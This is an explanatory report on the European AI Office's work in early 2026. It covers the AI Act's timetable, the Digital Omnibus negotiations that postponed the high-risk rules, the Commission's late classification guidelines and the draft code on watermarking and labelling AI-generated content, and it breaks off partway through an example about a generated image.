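# The European AI Office from January to March 2026

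## The AI Office and the AI Act's timetable at the start of 2026

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), that helps carry out the AI Act and supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's law on artificial intelligence. As a regulation, it binds companies directly in all 27 member states. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its rules had later starting dates, and at the start of 2026 the largest batch was due to apply on 2 August. Much of the office's work from January to March 2026 went into preparing for that date, while EU legislators discussed whether to postpone a large part of that batch.

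### Where the office sits

The AI Office is part of the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, the Commission department for digital policy, rather than a separate agency. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) created the office before the AI Act had passed. Under that decision, the office follows the department's annual management plan and draws its officials from the department's staff.

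The AI Act ties the AI Office even more closely to the European Commission. Its definitions, which the Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces, describe the office as a "function" of the Commission and treat any reference to the office in the law as a reference to the Commission. Under Article 88, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it must entrust that work to the office. The Commission would decide whether to fine a model maker, for instance, but the AI Office would investigate and draft the decision.

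The 2024 decision also gave the office many routine tasks. It develops methods for testing general-purpose models and looks into possible infringements. It helps the Commission draft guidelines and requests for technical standards, encourages codes of practice, and runs the secretariat of the AI Board, in which each member state has one representative.

Member states do most of the enforcement of the Act. National authorities supervise AI systems, which are products built around a trained model, while the Commission supervises general-purpose models. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note from the European Parliament's research service, calls this arrangement a hybrid. If a company sells a tool for screening job applicants that runs on GPT-5, a national authority checks the tool and the Commission checks OpenAI's model. The division is less clear when one company makes both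 the model and the system, and the 2024 decision singles out that case for the office's attention.

Each member state needs at least two kinds of authority for its share of the work. A notifying authority approves the independent bodies that assess certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. A market surveillance authority acts after the sale and can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name these authorities, and many missed the deadline. By Marcelin's count, the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states in March 2026. A country missing from the list may still have had an authority in charge, but seven months after the deadline, companies in most member states could not use the list to find out whom to contact.

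### What the AI Act regulates

Nearly everything that follows involves two roles, the provider and the deployer. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name, whether for money or for free. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work; private use at home does not count. For example, a software firm that sells a credit-scoring tool is a provider, and the bank that buys and uses it is a deployer.

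The strictest rules are the bans in Article 5, which cover manipulative and exploitative uses of AI and certain forms of social control and surveillance. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that Article 5 bans practices, not the underlying technology, so the same software can be lawful in one use and unlawful in another. This makes guidance important, but the Commission published its guidelines on the bans on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans had started to apply, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*.

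High-risk systems are legal but come with heavy requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and robustness. The text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page gives two routes into this category:

- Embedded systems are safety components of products under the EU product laws in Annex I of the Act, such as those on machinery or medical devices, or are such products themselves. They count as high-risk only if the product already needs an assessment by an outside body.
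- Stand-alone systems count as high-risk because of their use. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, among them recruitment, education and credit scoring.

Under the second route, a system on the Annex III list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or improves work that a human has already finished. This exception never applies to systems that profile people. The provider decides whether its system qualifies and must document that assessment before the product goes on sale. A provider that gets this wrong either carries out a full compliance programme unnecessarily or sells an illegal product. This is why the Act also requires the Commission to publish guidelines on the classification, with a list of practical examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not.

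Article 50 sets lighter transparency duties. Providers of chatbots and similar systems must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* explains that providers of generative AI must also put machine-readable marks in their output so that software can detect it as artificial. BSI's *EU AI Act Article 50 Transparency Obligations* (2026) lists separate duties for deployers, which cover deep fakes, AI-generated text on matters of public interest, emotion recognition and the sorting of people by biometric traits. The Act defines a deep fake as an AI-made or AI-altered image, sound or video that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely seem authentic.

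The last group of rules concerns general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Every GPAI provider must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most capable models, those "with systemic risk", must also notify the Commission when they know that they are developing such a model, and must assess and reduce the large-scale risks it could cause, for example to public health or security. The Act defines these models partly by whether their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the most advanced models improve.

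### Standards, guidelines and codes

The Act's requirements are broad. For example, it requires high-risk systems to be robust but does not specify which tests to run. Several kinds of document provide this detail, and their legal force varies considerably.

Harmonised standards are the most technical of them. European standards organisations write them at the European Commission's request, and a product that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. In May 2023 the Commission asked two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for high-risk AI. They missed the August 2025 deadline. The Commission calls standards "voluntary, but decisive for legal certainty", which seems right, because a company that doesn't use them can in principle prove compliance some other way, but it has to work out how to do so, and the authority has to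 work out how to check the proof.

Guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the law. They are not binding, but a company that ignores them takes a risk. A code of practice is a set of voluntary commitments that companies can sign to help show that they are meeting their duties. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes that adherence to the code for AI-generated content, for example, is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

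The best-known example is the GPAI code of 10 July 2025. *AI Act*, a timeline by the law firm Arendt, records that the Commission and the AI Board confirmed the code as an adequate tool on 1 August 2025. The duties it was meant to help with began the next day.

Implementing acts, unlike guidelines and codes, are binding. The Commission can adopt them where a law gives it the power to set details of how that law works, such as the steps of a procedure. It cannot use them to change the law itself.

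### The timetable on 1 January 2026

Article 113 of the Act sets a general starting date of 2 August 2026 and lists exceptions. The table combines the article's original wording, taken from Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application*, with the deadline for guidelines in Article 6 and the extra time for older models in Article 111.

| Date | What starts or falls due |
|---|---|
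| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices; general provisions, including staff training in AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of GPAI providers; EU-level governance; deadline for naming national authorities |
| 2 February 2026 | Commission guidelines on which systems are high-risk |
| 2 August 2026 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems; Article 50; most other remaining rules; the Commission's enforcement powers over GPAI providers |
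| 2 August 2027 | Rules for embedded high-risk systems; compliance of GPAI models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |

For one year, GPAI providers had legal duties that the Commission had no formal means of compelling them to meet. The duties are in Chapter V, which Article 113 starts early, in August 2025. The powers to demand information, evaluate models and order changes are in Chapter IX, which is not on the list of exceptions and so starts on the general date, August 2026. The chapter on penalties also starts early, but the legislators specifically excluded Article 101, which contains the fines for GPAI providers. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the change in August 2026 as a move from engaging informally with providers to being able to compel them.

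The rules are looser for products already on the market, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 111*. Providers of GPAI models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A high-risk system that was on the market before 2 August 2026 is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly after that date. If the system is meant for public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A company that released a stand-alone system by July 2026 and left its design alone could therefore avoid the high-risk requirements indefinitely, as long as the system was not meant for public authorities.

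In January 2026, everyone had to plan around these dates. Legislators later moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and for embedded ones to 2 August 2028, as the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now shows. Nobody could count on that change during the first quarter.

### Changing the law before August

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the Act. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) gave two main reasons: the standards for high-risk systems were late, and setting up the national authorities and the bodies that assess products was also behind schedule. It mainly proposed that the high-risk rules start only once standards or other support tools were available, with a final date by which the rules would apply regardless.

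The Commission could not make this change alone. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, had adopted the AI Act together under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, and an amendment must follow the same procedure. The Commission first makes a proposal, and the Parliament and the Council each work out a position, known as a negotiating mandate. Negotiators from the two institutions then meet the Commission in trilogues, closed meetings where they negotiate the text. Any deal they reach is provisional until the Parliament and the Council each formally approve it, and the new law must be published in the EU's Official Journal before it can take effect.

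The AI Act took seven months to go from political agreement to publication, according to European Sources Online. Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023, the Parliament approved it in March 2024 and the Council in May, and it was published on 12 July. The Digital Omnibus on AI had about eight and a half months for the entire legislative process. At the AI Act's pace, negotiators would have needed a deal by around New Year 2026, but neither institution had a negotiating mandate by then. The Council adopted its mandate on 13 March 2026 and the Parliament on 26 March, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), so trilogues could not start until the end of the quarter.

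The hurry arose because the dates in Article 113 take effect automatically. Without an amendment in force by 2 August 2026, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems would have begun to apply that day, whether or not standards were ready. A postponement in October, for example, would have had to suspend duties that already bound companies, and careful companies would by then have paid for the compliance work it was supposed to spare them. Even a punctual amendment could not entirely prevent such spending, because a provider setting its budget in February had to guess which timetable would apply. The legislators met the deadline with nine days to spare when the Official Journal published the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on 24 July.

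The proposal did not change the start date of the Commission's powers over GPAI providers, which remained 2 August 2026. The AI Office had four main tasks during the quarter. It had to support the Commission in the talks on the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would decide when the high-risk rules began and how many AI systems the office would supervise. It had to prepare the high-risk guidelines, for which the Commission missed the deadline of 2 February. It had to help produce a voluntary code on marking and labelling AI-generated content before Article 50 began to apply. It also had to set up the procedures and find the staff to supervise GPAI providers once the Commission's powers began.

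## What the Council and Parliament wanted from the Digital Omnibus on AI

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, fifteen months after the AI Act entered into force. It reopened the Act because the standards, the national authorities and the bodies that assess products were behind schedule. A company could therefore reach August 2026 with no standard to follow and nobody to certify its product. The Commission also cited missing guidance, much of which it was responsible for writing itself.

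The Commission estimated that the amendments would save €297 million to €433 million. It did not carry out an impact assessment, because it considered the changes technical and saw no options worth comparing. This reasoning is hard to accept for the most important change, the delay of the high-risk rules, because there was an obvious alternative, which the Council and Parliament both later chose.

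### The delay mechanism

The Commission wanted the start of the high-risk rules to depend on whether companies had adequate support for complying with them. That support could be harmonised standards, Commission guidelines or common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission can adopt when standards are missing. Once the Commission had confirmed in a formal decision that the support was available, the rules would start six months later for stand-alone systems and twelve months later for embedded ones. Without such a decision, they would start anyway on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for embedded ones.

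The table shows when the high-risk rules would start to apply to a company's tool for ranking job applicants, which is a stand-alone high-risk system. The first two confirmation dates are invented.

| Commission confirms that support is available | Start under the Commission's proposal | Start with a fixed date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | 1 June 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
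| Not by 2 June 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |

The cut-off in the last row comes from slides that the Commission showed to member states in December 2025, which the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025) reproduces. A decision after 2 June 2027 would have served no purpose, because the six months' notice would have ended after the final date.

The mechanism could start the rules before December 2027 but could not delay them beyond then. If the standards were still missing at that point, the company would have to comply without them under either version. Under the Commission's version, the rules would start early only once some support existed. But the company might get only six months' notice of its deadline, which is not long for documenting training data, setting up human oversight and testing the product.

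The Commission argued that the original timetable had failed because its dates were set without regard to how long the preparations would take, and that the final dates made the new system predictable enough. Several governments weren't persuaded. In late February, Ireland called fixed extensions essential for legal certainty, according to the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), which collects the views of 21 member states. Denmark also supported fixed dates but pointed out that a date in the law does not ensure that the guidance will be ready. It wanted the guidance to be available at least six months before the rules applied.

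The Parliament's reasons were much the same. Its members wanted "predictability and legal certainty", according to the press release in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Both the Council and the Parliament turned the Commission's latest possible start dates into the only start dates. This ruled out an earlier start, which mattered mainly to people who wanted the protections as soon as possible.

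### The three texts compared

*Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) compared the three positions shortly before the Parliament's vote. The table combines that comparison with the Council's press release, reprinted in EACCNY's *Council Agrees Position to Streamline Rules on Artificial Intelligence*, and the summary in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The marking deadlines come from SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* (2026), and the Council's position on AI literacy comes from its February draft.

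| Issue | Commission | Council | Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk rules | Six or twelve months after confirmation; at the latest 2 December 2027 (stand-alone) and 2 August 2028 (embedded) | Fixed: 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Same fixed dates as the Council |
| Marking AI content: deadline for generators on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | No change announced | 2 November 2026 |
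| Registering systems whose providers claim an exception from the high-risk category | No longer required | Required, in simplified form | Required, in simplified form |
| Using sensitive personal data to correct bias | Open to all providers and deployers where "necessary" | Only where "strictly necessary" | Only where strictly necessary |
| AI literacy of staff | Commission and member states encourage companies; companies have no binding duty | As proposed, with recommendations from the AI Board | Companies must take steps to improve it, with public support |
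| Products already under sector laws | No general relief from AI Act duties | Commission guidance on keeping the burden low | Lighter AI Act duties |

The Council and Parliament wanted to keep a registration requirement that the Commission wanted to drop. Under the original Act, a provider that claims the exception for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk must enter the system in a public EU database. The Commission told member states that providers would still have to document their reasoning, and that authorities could overrule them and fine those who used the exception to get around the rules. The lawmakers had the better argument, because an authority can only ask for the documents if it knows that the system exists, and the database is an obvious way to find out.

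A company often can't tell whether its hiring tool rejects one ethnic group more often unless it knows which applicants belong to that group. EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data, such as a person's ethnic origin or health. The AI Act already made an exception for providers of high-risk systems to check for bias, and all three institutions agreed to extend it to other providers and to deployers. The Commission wanted to allow this use where "necessary", arguing that the word matched the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, and that the other safeguards would stay in place. The Council and the Parliament insisted on strict necessity, which leaves less room for a company to collect sensitive data because it is convenient.

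The Commission objected that the existing AI literacy duty was vague yet exposed companies to fines. The Parliament kept a duty for companies but asked them to take measures rather than reach a "sufficient" level of literacy.

The disagreement over sector laws was the hardest to resolve. A medical device that contains AI has to meet both the AI Act and the EU's rules on medical devices, and its maker may have to document similar things twice. The Parliament wanted lighter AI Act duties for such products, including radio equipment and toys. The Council preferred to keep the duties unchanged and have the Commission explain how to meet both sets of rules with less work.

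### The AI Office's own powers

The proposal would also have amended Article 75 to make the AI Office the supervisor of AI systems built on a GPAI model from the same provider. OpenAI, for example, makes both ChatGPT and the model behind it, so the office would have supervised the chatbot as well as the model. A national authority would have supervised a recruitment tool that another company built on the same model. Products under the sector laws in Annex I would also have stayed with national authorities.

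The office would also take over supervision of AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission already supervises these services under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. It argued that having one supervisor would be more coherent and cheaper, requiring 53 posts at the Commission instead of an estimated 117 across the member states.

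Member states asked whether an office inside the Commission would be independent enough. The Commission replied that the office would have the powers of a market surveillance authority without being one, so the independence requirements for national authorities did not apply to it. That answers the legal question but not the underlying concern that the Commission also promotes the European AI industry and negotiates with the governments of countries where the largest AI companies are based. The Commission also pointed out that it already enforces competition law without a separate agency.

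The Council accepted the transfer but listed areas where national authorities would remain in charge: law enforcement, border management, the courts and financial institutions. For instance, a bank that builds its own model and runs a credit-scoring system on it would still deal with its national supervisor.

The Parliament was more concerned that the AI Office might not act. It supported the office's powers over AI in large platforms but added a fallback. If the Commission had not opened proceedings over an infringement, the authority in the country where the platform has its main EU establishment could step in. The Parliament also called for adequate money, technical resources and staff, including enough people with an in-depth understanding of AI. If the office's powers were exclusive, no other authority could take up the cases it lacked the staff to open.

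### Grok and the new ban

The Commission's proposal included no new prohibited practice. Pressure to add one arose because users had got Grok, the chatbot on the social platform X, to produce sexualised images of real people without their consent. In January 2026 the Commission ordered X to keep its internal records about Grok. In mid-January, 57 members of the European Parliament (MEPs), from the centre-right to the far left, asked the Commission to ban AI nudity apps under the AI Act. MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026) adds that the Commission had missed an August 2025 deadline to review the list of banned practices.

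On 26 January, the Commission opened an investigation under the DSA into whether X had done enough to prevent the spread of illegal content, including child sexual abuse material. Andrews's *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps* gives the date as 25 January. At a parliamentary hearing on 26 January, Prabhat Agarwal, who heads the Commission unit for digital services and platforms, said that the DSA covers a platform's systems and processes, so the quickest way to remove a particular image is an order from a national authority. He could not promise when the investigation would end, and said that an outright ban on nudity apps might be a matter for the AI Act.

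A DSA case against X would also do little about a small website that exists only to undress people in photographs. Laura Caroli, who had helped negotiate the original Act, wrote that member states considered bans "almost toxic" at the time and that only "a massive cross-country scandal" would have changed their minds. The scandal over Grok seems to have changed their position on bans.

In the Council, Spain proposed adding a ban. Belgium, Ireland and Slovenia supported the aim, though Belgium didn't want the ban to delay the rest of the law and Slovenia warned against duplicating existing rules. Finland objected to adding any new prohibition because the extra negotiation would push adoption closer to August and give companies less notice. Most governments evidently accepted this risk.

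The Council's version covered AI practices that generate non-consensual sexual or intimate content or child sexual abuse material. The Parliament's version covered systems that create or alter realistic images or videos to show a person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity without that person's consent. It exempted systems with effective safeguards that stop users from making such images.

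The exemption matters most for general image generators. Either version would clearly cover an app that advertises undressing people. But a user who finds the right wording can often get the same picture from a general generator, and without an exemption its provider could be liable each time. With the exemption, the dispute would be over what counts as "effective", since filters can reduce misuse without eliminating it.

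### Objections to the package

The EU's data protection authorities gave their joint opinion on 20 January. They supported making the Act easier to apply but wanted stronger safeguards for fundamental rights, according to a timeline on Mondaq, a legal news site. The Council took up some of their concerns in its mandate, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI update* (2026).

Civil society critics also worried that simplification would weaken fundamental rights. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) warned that reopening the Act could upset the fragile balance its negotiators had reached. Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot deputy minister who spoke for the Council presidency, replied that the changes would bring legal certainty and make the rules more proportionate. The Commission replied that it did not expect the Act's effect on fundamental rights to change, because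 the amendments altered neither which systems the Act regulated nor what it required of them.

This describes the requirements fairly but leaves out the effect of the delay. According to the Commission's slides, no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. Until then, Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk AI, has no practical effect. A rejected job applicant would therefore wait 16 months longer for that right.

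Some effects of the delay will continue after it ends, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 ties the exemption for high-risk systems already on the market to the new dates. A single unit sold before the relevant date also exempts later units of the same model. A hiring tool for private employers that first goes on sale in November 2027 can therefore stay outside the high-risk requirements until its design changes significantly. Under the original timetable, it would have had to comply from its first day on sale.

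### From the mandates to the final law

The member states' ambassadors adopted the Council's mandate on 13 March. The text curbed the Commission's ambitions, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 approve negotiating mandate for revision of AI Act*. On 18 March the Parliament's committees on the internal market and civil liberties approved their report by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted* records. The full Parliament followed on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. The first trilogue took place the same day, according to Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026).

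The negotiators aimed for a deal by 28 April. According to an article on Mondaq, they missed that date because they could not agree on the products covered by sector laws. They reached a provisional agreement on 7 May. The Parliament approved it on 16 June, with much less support than in March. The vote was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council approved it on 29 June, and Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July, three days after its publication.

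Where the Council and the Parliament had both opposed the Commission's proposal, their version became law. The rules for high-risk systems apply from fixed dates, providers must still register systems for which they claim an exception from the high-risk classification, though with less information, and companies may use sensitive data to correct bias only where strictly necessary. The Parliament largely prevailed on AI literacy. Companies must take measures to support it but need not guarantee any particular level. The deadline for marking the output of older generative AI systems became 2 December 2026, one month later than the Parliament had wanted and two months earlier than the Commission had proposed.

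The compromise on sector laws has several parts:

- Machinery moves almost entirely out of the AI Act. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.
- For other products, such as medical devices, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where it will limit AI Act duties because a sector law already protects people equally well. In the negotiating document of 8 May, which sets the texts out in four columns, the recital explaining this solution appears only under the draft agreement and in neither mandate.
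- The Council got its guidance on meeting both sets of rules, due by 1 August 2027.

The new ban covers child sexual abuse material, as the Council wanted, and takes safeguards into account, as the Parliament wanted. Providers may not sell a system that is intended to make the prohibited material, or one that foreseeably and repeatably produces it and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system to make the material. Private users are not deployers under the Act, so other laws, including criminal law, still govern what they do. The ban applies from 2 December 2026.

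The lawmakers kept the Council's exceptions to the AI Office's powers and added critical infrastructure to them. They also extended the office's role to cases where two companies in the same group make the model and the system. They reduced the Parliament's fallback to a right for national authorities to request action from the office, which has four months to say whether it will act and, if not, why.

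The Commission had wanted to define the office's enforcement powers later, in an implementing act. The lawmakers wrote most of them into the law instead, including inspections of business premises, fines and daily penalty payments. They also required that the office receive adequate resources, as the Parliament had asked, but left the amount to the EU's normal budget procedure.

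## The late high-risk guidelines and the draft code on labelling AI content

The European Commission missed the AI Act's deadline of 2 February 2026, set in Article 6(5), for publishing guidelines on which systems the high-risk rules would cover. Companies were still waiting for the guidelines while the Council and the Parliament were deciding when the rules should start. The AI Office's other large piece of guidance that quarter, a voluntary code on marking and labelling AI-generated content, was roughly on schedule.

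### How Article 6 classifies a system

Under Article 6(1), an embedded system is high-risk only if its product needs an outside assessment. Classification also depends largely on what counts as a safety component. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* (2026), a component qualifies if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure could endanger them. Software that stops a surgical robot's arm when the patient moves would qualify. Software that arranges the surgeon's screen probably would not, unless a frozen display could lead to an injury.

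Such doubts were common enough that the European Parliament and Council addressed them in the amended Act. The legislators excluded AI that serves only purposes such as convenience, efficiency or performance, but kept any system whose failure would endanger health or safety. They also excluded products that need an outside assessment only because of other risks, such as radio interference.

Under Article 6(2), whether a stand-alone system is high-risk depends on what its provider intends it to do. Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts and democratic processes. To be high-risk, a system must be intended for one of the specific uses the annex lists within these areas, such as filtering job applications.

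The exemption for systems that pose no significant risk, in Article 6(3), has four alternative conditions. In recruitment, they might apply to these tools:

- A tool that sorts applications by the job they are for performs a narrow procedural task.
- A tool that tidies up the wording of a recruiter's finished interview report improves the result of completed human work.
- A tool that alerts a manager when a recruiter's decisions depart from earlier practice detects patterns in decisions. It must not replace or influence the recruiter's assessment without proper human review.
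- A tool that translates applications before a recruiter reads them performs a preparatory task.

The examples in the Commission's later draft were similarly modest. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission’s new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* mentions classifying documents, reorganising information and supplying references to regulations, as long as the system does not assess the individual case.

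A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their likely performance at work. Many hiring tools therefore cannot use the exemption. A tool that ranks applicants by how well they would do the job, for example, is high-risk even if a recruiter reads every file afterwards.

### A case the Act left open

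Suppose a company sells a general writing assistant that can summarise, translate and compare documents. Its terms of service forbid customers to use it for hiring decisions, but its website shows a recruiter uploading forty CVs and asking for the best five. Whether the assistant is high-risk depends on whether hiring is part of its "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The Act doesn't explain what happens when these contradict each other, so in February 2026 a lawyer could have argued either that the assistant was high-risk or that it wasn't.

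The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, would decide the matter against the company. Under the draft, an exclusion in the terms of service does not help a provider whose overall presentation promotes the excluded use. The company would have to change its website or meet the high-risk requirements.

Under the draft, if a company presents its system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. This is hard to reconcile with the Act, which distinguishes a system's intended purpose from its "reasonably foreseeable misuse". But under the opposite reading, the maker of a general assistant could avoid the high-risk rules by never mentioning recruitment, which can't be what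 the legislators wanted either. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can give a binding answer. Until it does, national authorities will probably start from the Commission's reading, as Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) points out.

The classification also affects who has to do the compliance work. If the company clearly rules out use in hiring in all its materials, including its website, but a customer sets the assistant up to rank applicants, the customer can become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. An employer that bought the assistant as a writing tool would then be responsible for its technical documentation and risk management.

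Companies that had guessed optimistically in February about the high-risk rules would have found the draft guidelines in May stricter than they expected. According to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), the draft interprets the outside-assessment condition for products broadly, and the Article 6(3) exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

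### Two missed dates

The Commission had started collecting views early. Its first consultation on classifying AI systems as high-risk ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk* (2025), and the AI Office held a workshop on the subject in December.

Renate Nikolay, the deputy head of the Commission department that includes the AI Office, gave the public warning on 26 January 2026, a week before the deadline. She told a parliamentary committee that the Digital Omnibus on AI would give "a bit more time to work on either guidelines or specification or standards". Duball (2026) reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that Nikolay's aim was legal certainty, with "the full system in place" before the rules applied.

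After missing the 2 February deadline, the Commission planned to publish draft guidelines by the end of the month. Annexa's *EU AI Act Timeline 2026* (2026) expected final adoption in March or April. In late February, the Commission confirmed to the news site Euractiv that the draft would also be late, which CADE's *EU Commission to delay high risk AI guidance* counts as the second missed deadline. This time the Commission announced only a "revised timeline". The draft appeared on 19 May, fifteen weeks after the final text was due.

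The Commission said it needed time to work through a large amount of feedback. The task was big, since the draft has 451 numbered paragraphs and examples for every area in Annex III. But the consultation had closed more than six months before the deadline, which the Commission had known since 2024. Barnes & Thornburg also blame the slow appointment of national enforcers. That is a good reason to postpone the rules, but a weak one for the Commission not publishing its own interpretation of them.

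A more serious criticism is that the Commission benefited from its own delay, whether or not the delay was deliberate. More than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause, largely because guidance and standards were missing. Duball concludes that the Commission's lateness played a key role in speeding the amendments through. The lateness can't have prompted the amendments, because the Commission proposed them in November 2025, before the guidelines were due. But each missed date made it harder to argue that companies could be ready by August. Under the Commission's proposed delay mechanism, late guidance could even have postponed the rules directly.

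The draft high-risk guidelines were no longer urgent when they came out, because negotiators had agreed twelve days earlier to postpone the high-risk rules. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) remarks that the Commission had produced the rigorous guidance industry wanted just as the deadlines moved.

The Commission later extended the deadline for comments from 23 June to 23 July. According to Secure Privacy, it promised to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, but it appears not to have done so by late November. It was then still collecting comments on a separate template for assessing how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

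The amended Act gives the Commission until August 2027 to publish the classification guidelines, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). If the Commission used all of that time, providers of stand-alone systems would have four months between the final guidelines and the start of the rules in December 2027, compared with six under the original timetable.

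### What Article 50 requires

The transparency duties in Article 50 were still due to start on 2 August 2026. The code of practice covers only the duties on AI-generated content, not those on chatbots and emotion recognition.

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text. Their marking methods must be effective (people can use the marks), interoperable (other companies' software can read them), robust (the marks survive ordinary editing) and reliable (they rarely produce false results). The Act applies these requirements only "as far as this is technically feasible" and allows providers to take costs and the state of the art into account.

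Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper does not need to label an AI-written article that its editor has checked and takes responsibility for, but a website that publishes such articles automatically must label them. The law firm Philip Lee (2026) adds that neither this duty nor the one for deep fakes applies where the law authorises the use for detecting or prosecuting crime. Under Article 50(5), the information must be clear and must reach people by the time they first encounter the content.

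Independent experts drafted the code in two working groups, one for providers and one for deployers, while the AI Office organised the process. They published a first draft on 17 December 2025, according to Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline* (2026), and took comments until 23 January. The second draft followed on 5 March and was open for comments until 30 March.

### The second draft's rules for providers

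Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) consider that no single marking technique yet meets all four of the Act's requirements, so the *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* would require signatories to use at least two layers of marking.

The first layer is metadata, information stored in the file alongside the picture or sound. It records whether AI generated or altered the content, an identifier, and how to reach the provider's detection tool. The provider signs it digitally so that software can detect tampering. Metadata can hold a lot of information, but simply saving or uploading the file can remove it.

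The other layer is a watermark that people cannot perceive. In an image, this can be a slight pattern in the pixels, which remains when the metadata is lost. The draft exempts very short texts, which have too few words to hide a reliable pattern. Plain text also has nowhere to store metadata, and the draft encourages but does not require providers to offer a signed certificate that users can download with the text.

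Audio, images and video would need an additional watermark that anyone can read, which would point to the right detection tool and to the metadata's identifier. Its main use would be to save a journalist from trying every company's detector. The drafters acknowledge that this public watermark offers no security guarantees, and they exempt it from the requirement to withstand deliberate attacks.

The draft also allows providers to keep fingerprints or logs, but does not require it. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the content, which the provider can later compare with a suspicious file. The provider stores it separately, so nobody can strip it from the content. But this requires a growing database of what users have made, which adds costs and privacy risks. The draft rules out any general commitment to log users' prompts.

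Signatories must offer a free detection tool or interface so that people can check the marks. It must show whether a result is based on metadata, a watermark or something else and, where technically feasible, how confident the provider is in the result. The provider may not keep copies of the files that people upload. If it goes out of business, it must give its detector to the authorities so that they can still identify its old content.

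The testing rules are less exact. Providers must measure how often their detectors miss AI content and how often they wrongly flag human work. Both rates must be "low", but the reliability rule sets no numerical threshold. Providers must also test against cropping, compression, screenshots and deliberate attacks, such as copying a watermark onto a genuine photograph to discredit it.

### One image from generator to repost

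Suppose an advertising agency working on an insurance campaign uses an image generator to make a realistic picture of a real town square under water. The generator adds signed metadata and both watermarks to the file. The picture is a deep fake under the Act's definition because it shows an existing place and looks authentic. The agency is a deployer, so it adds a visible label before posting the picture on a social network.

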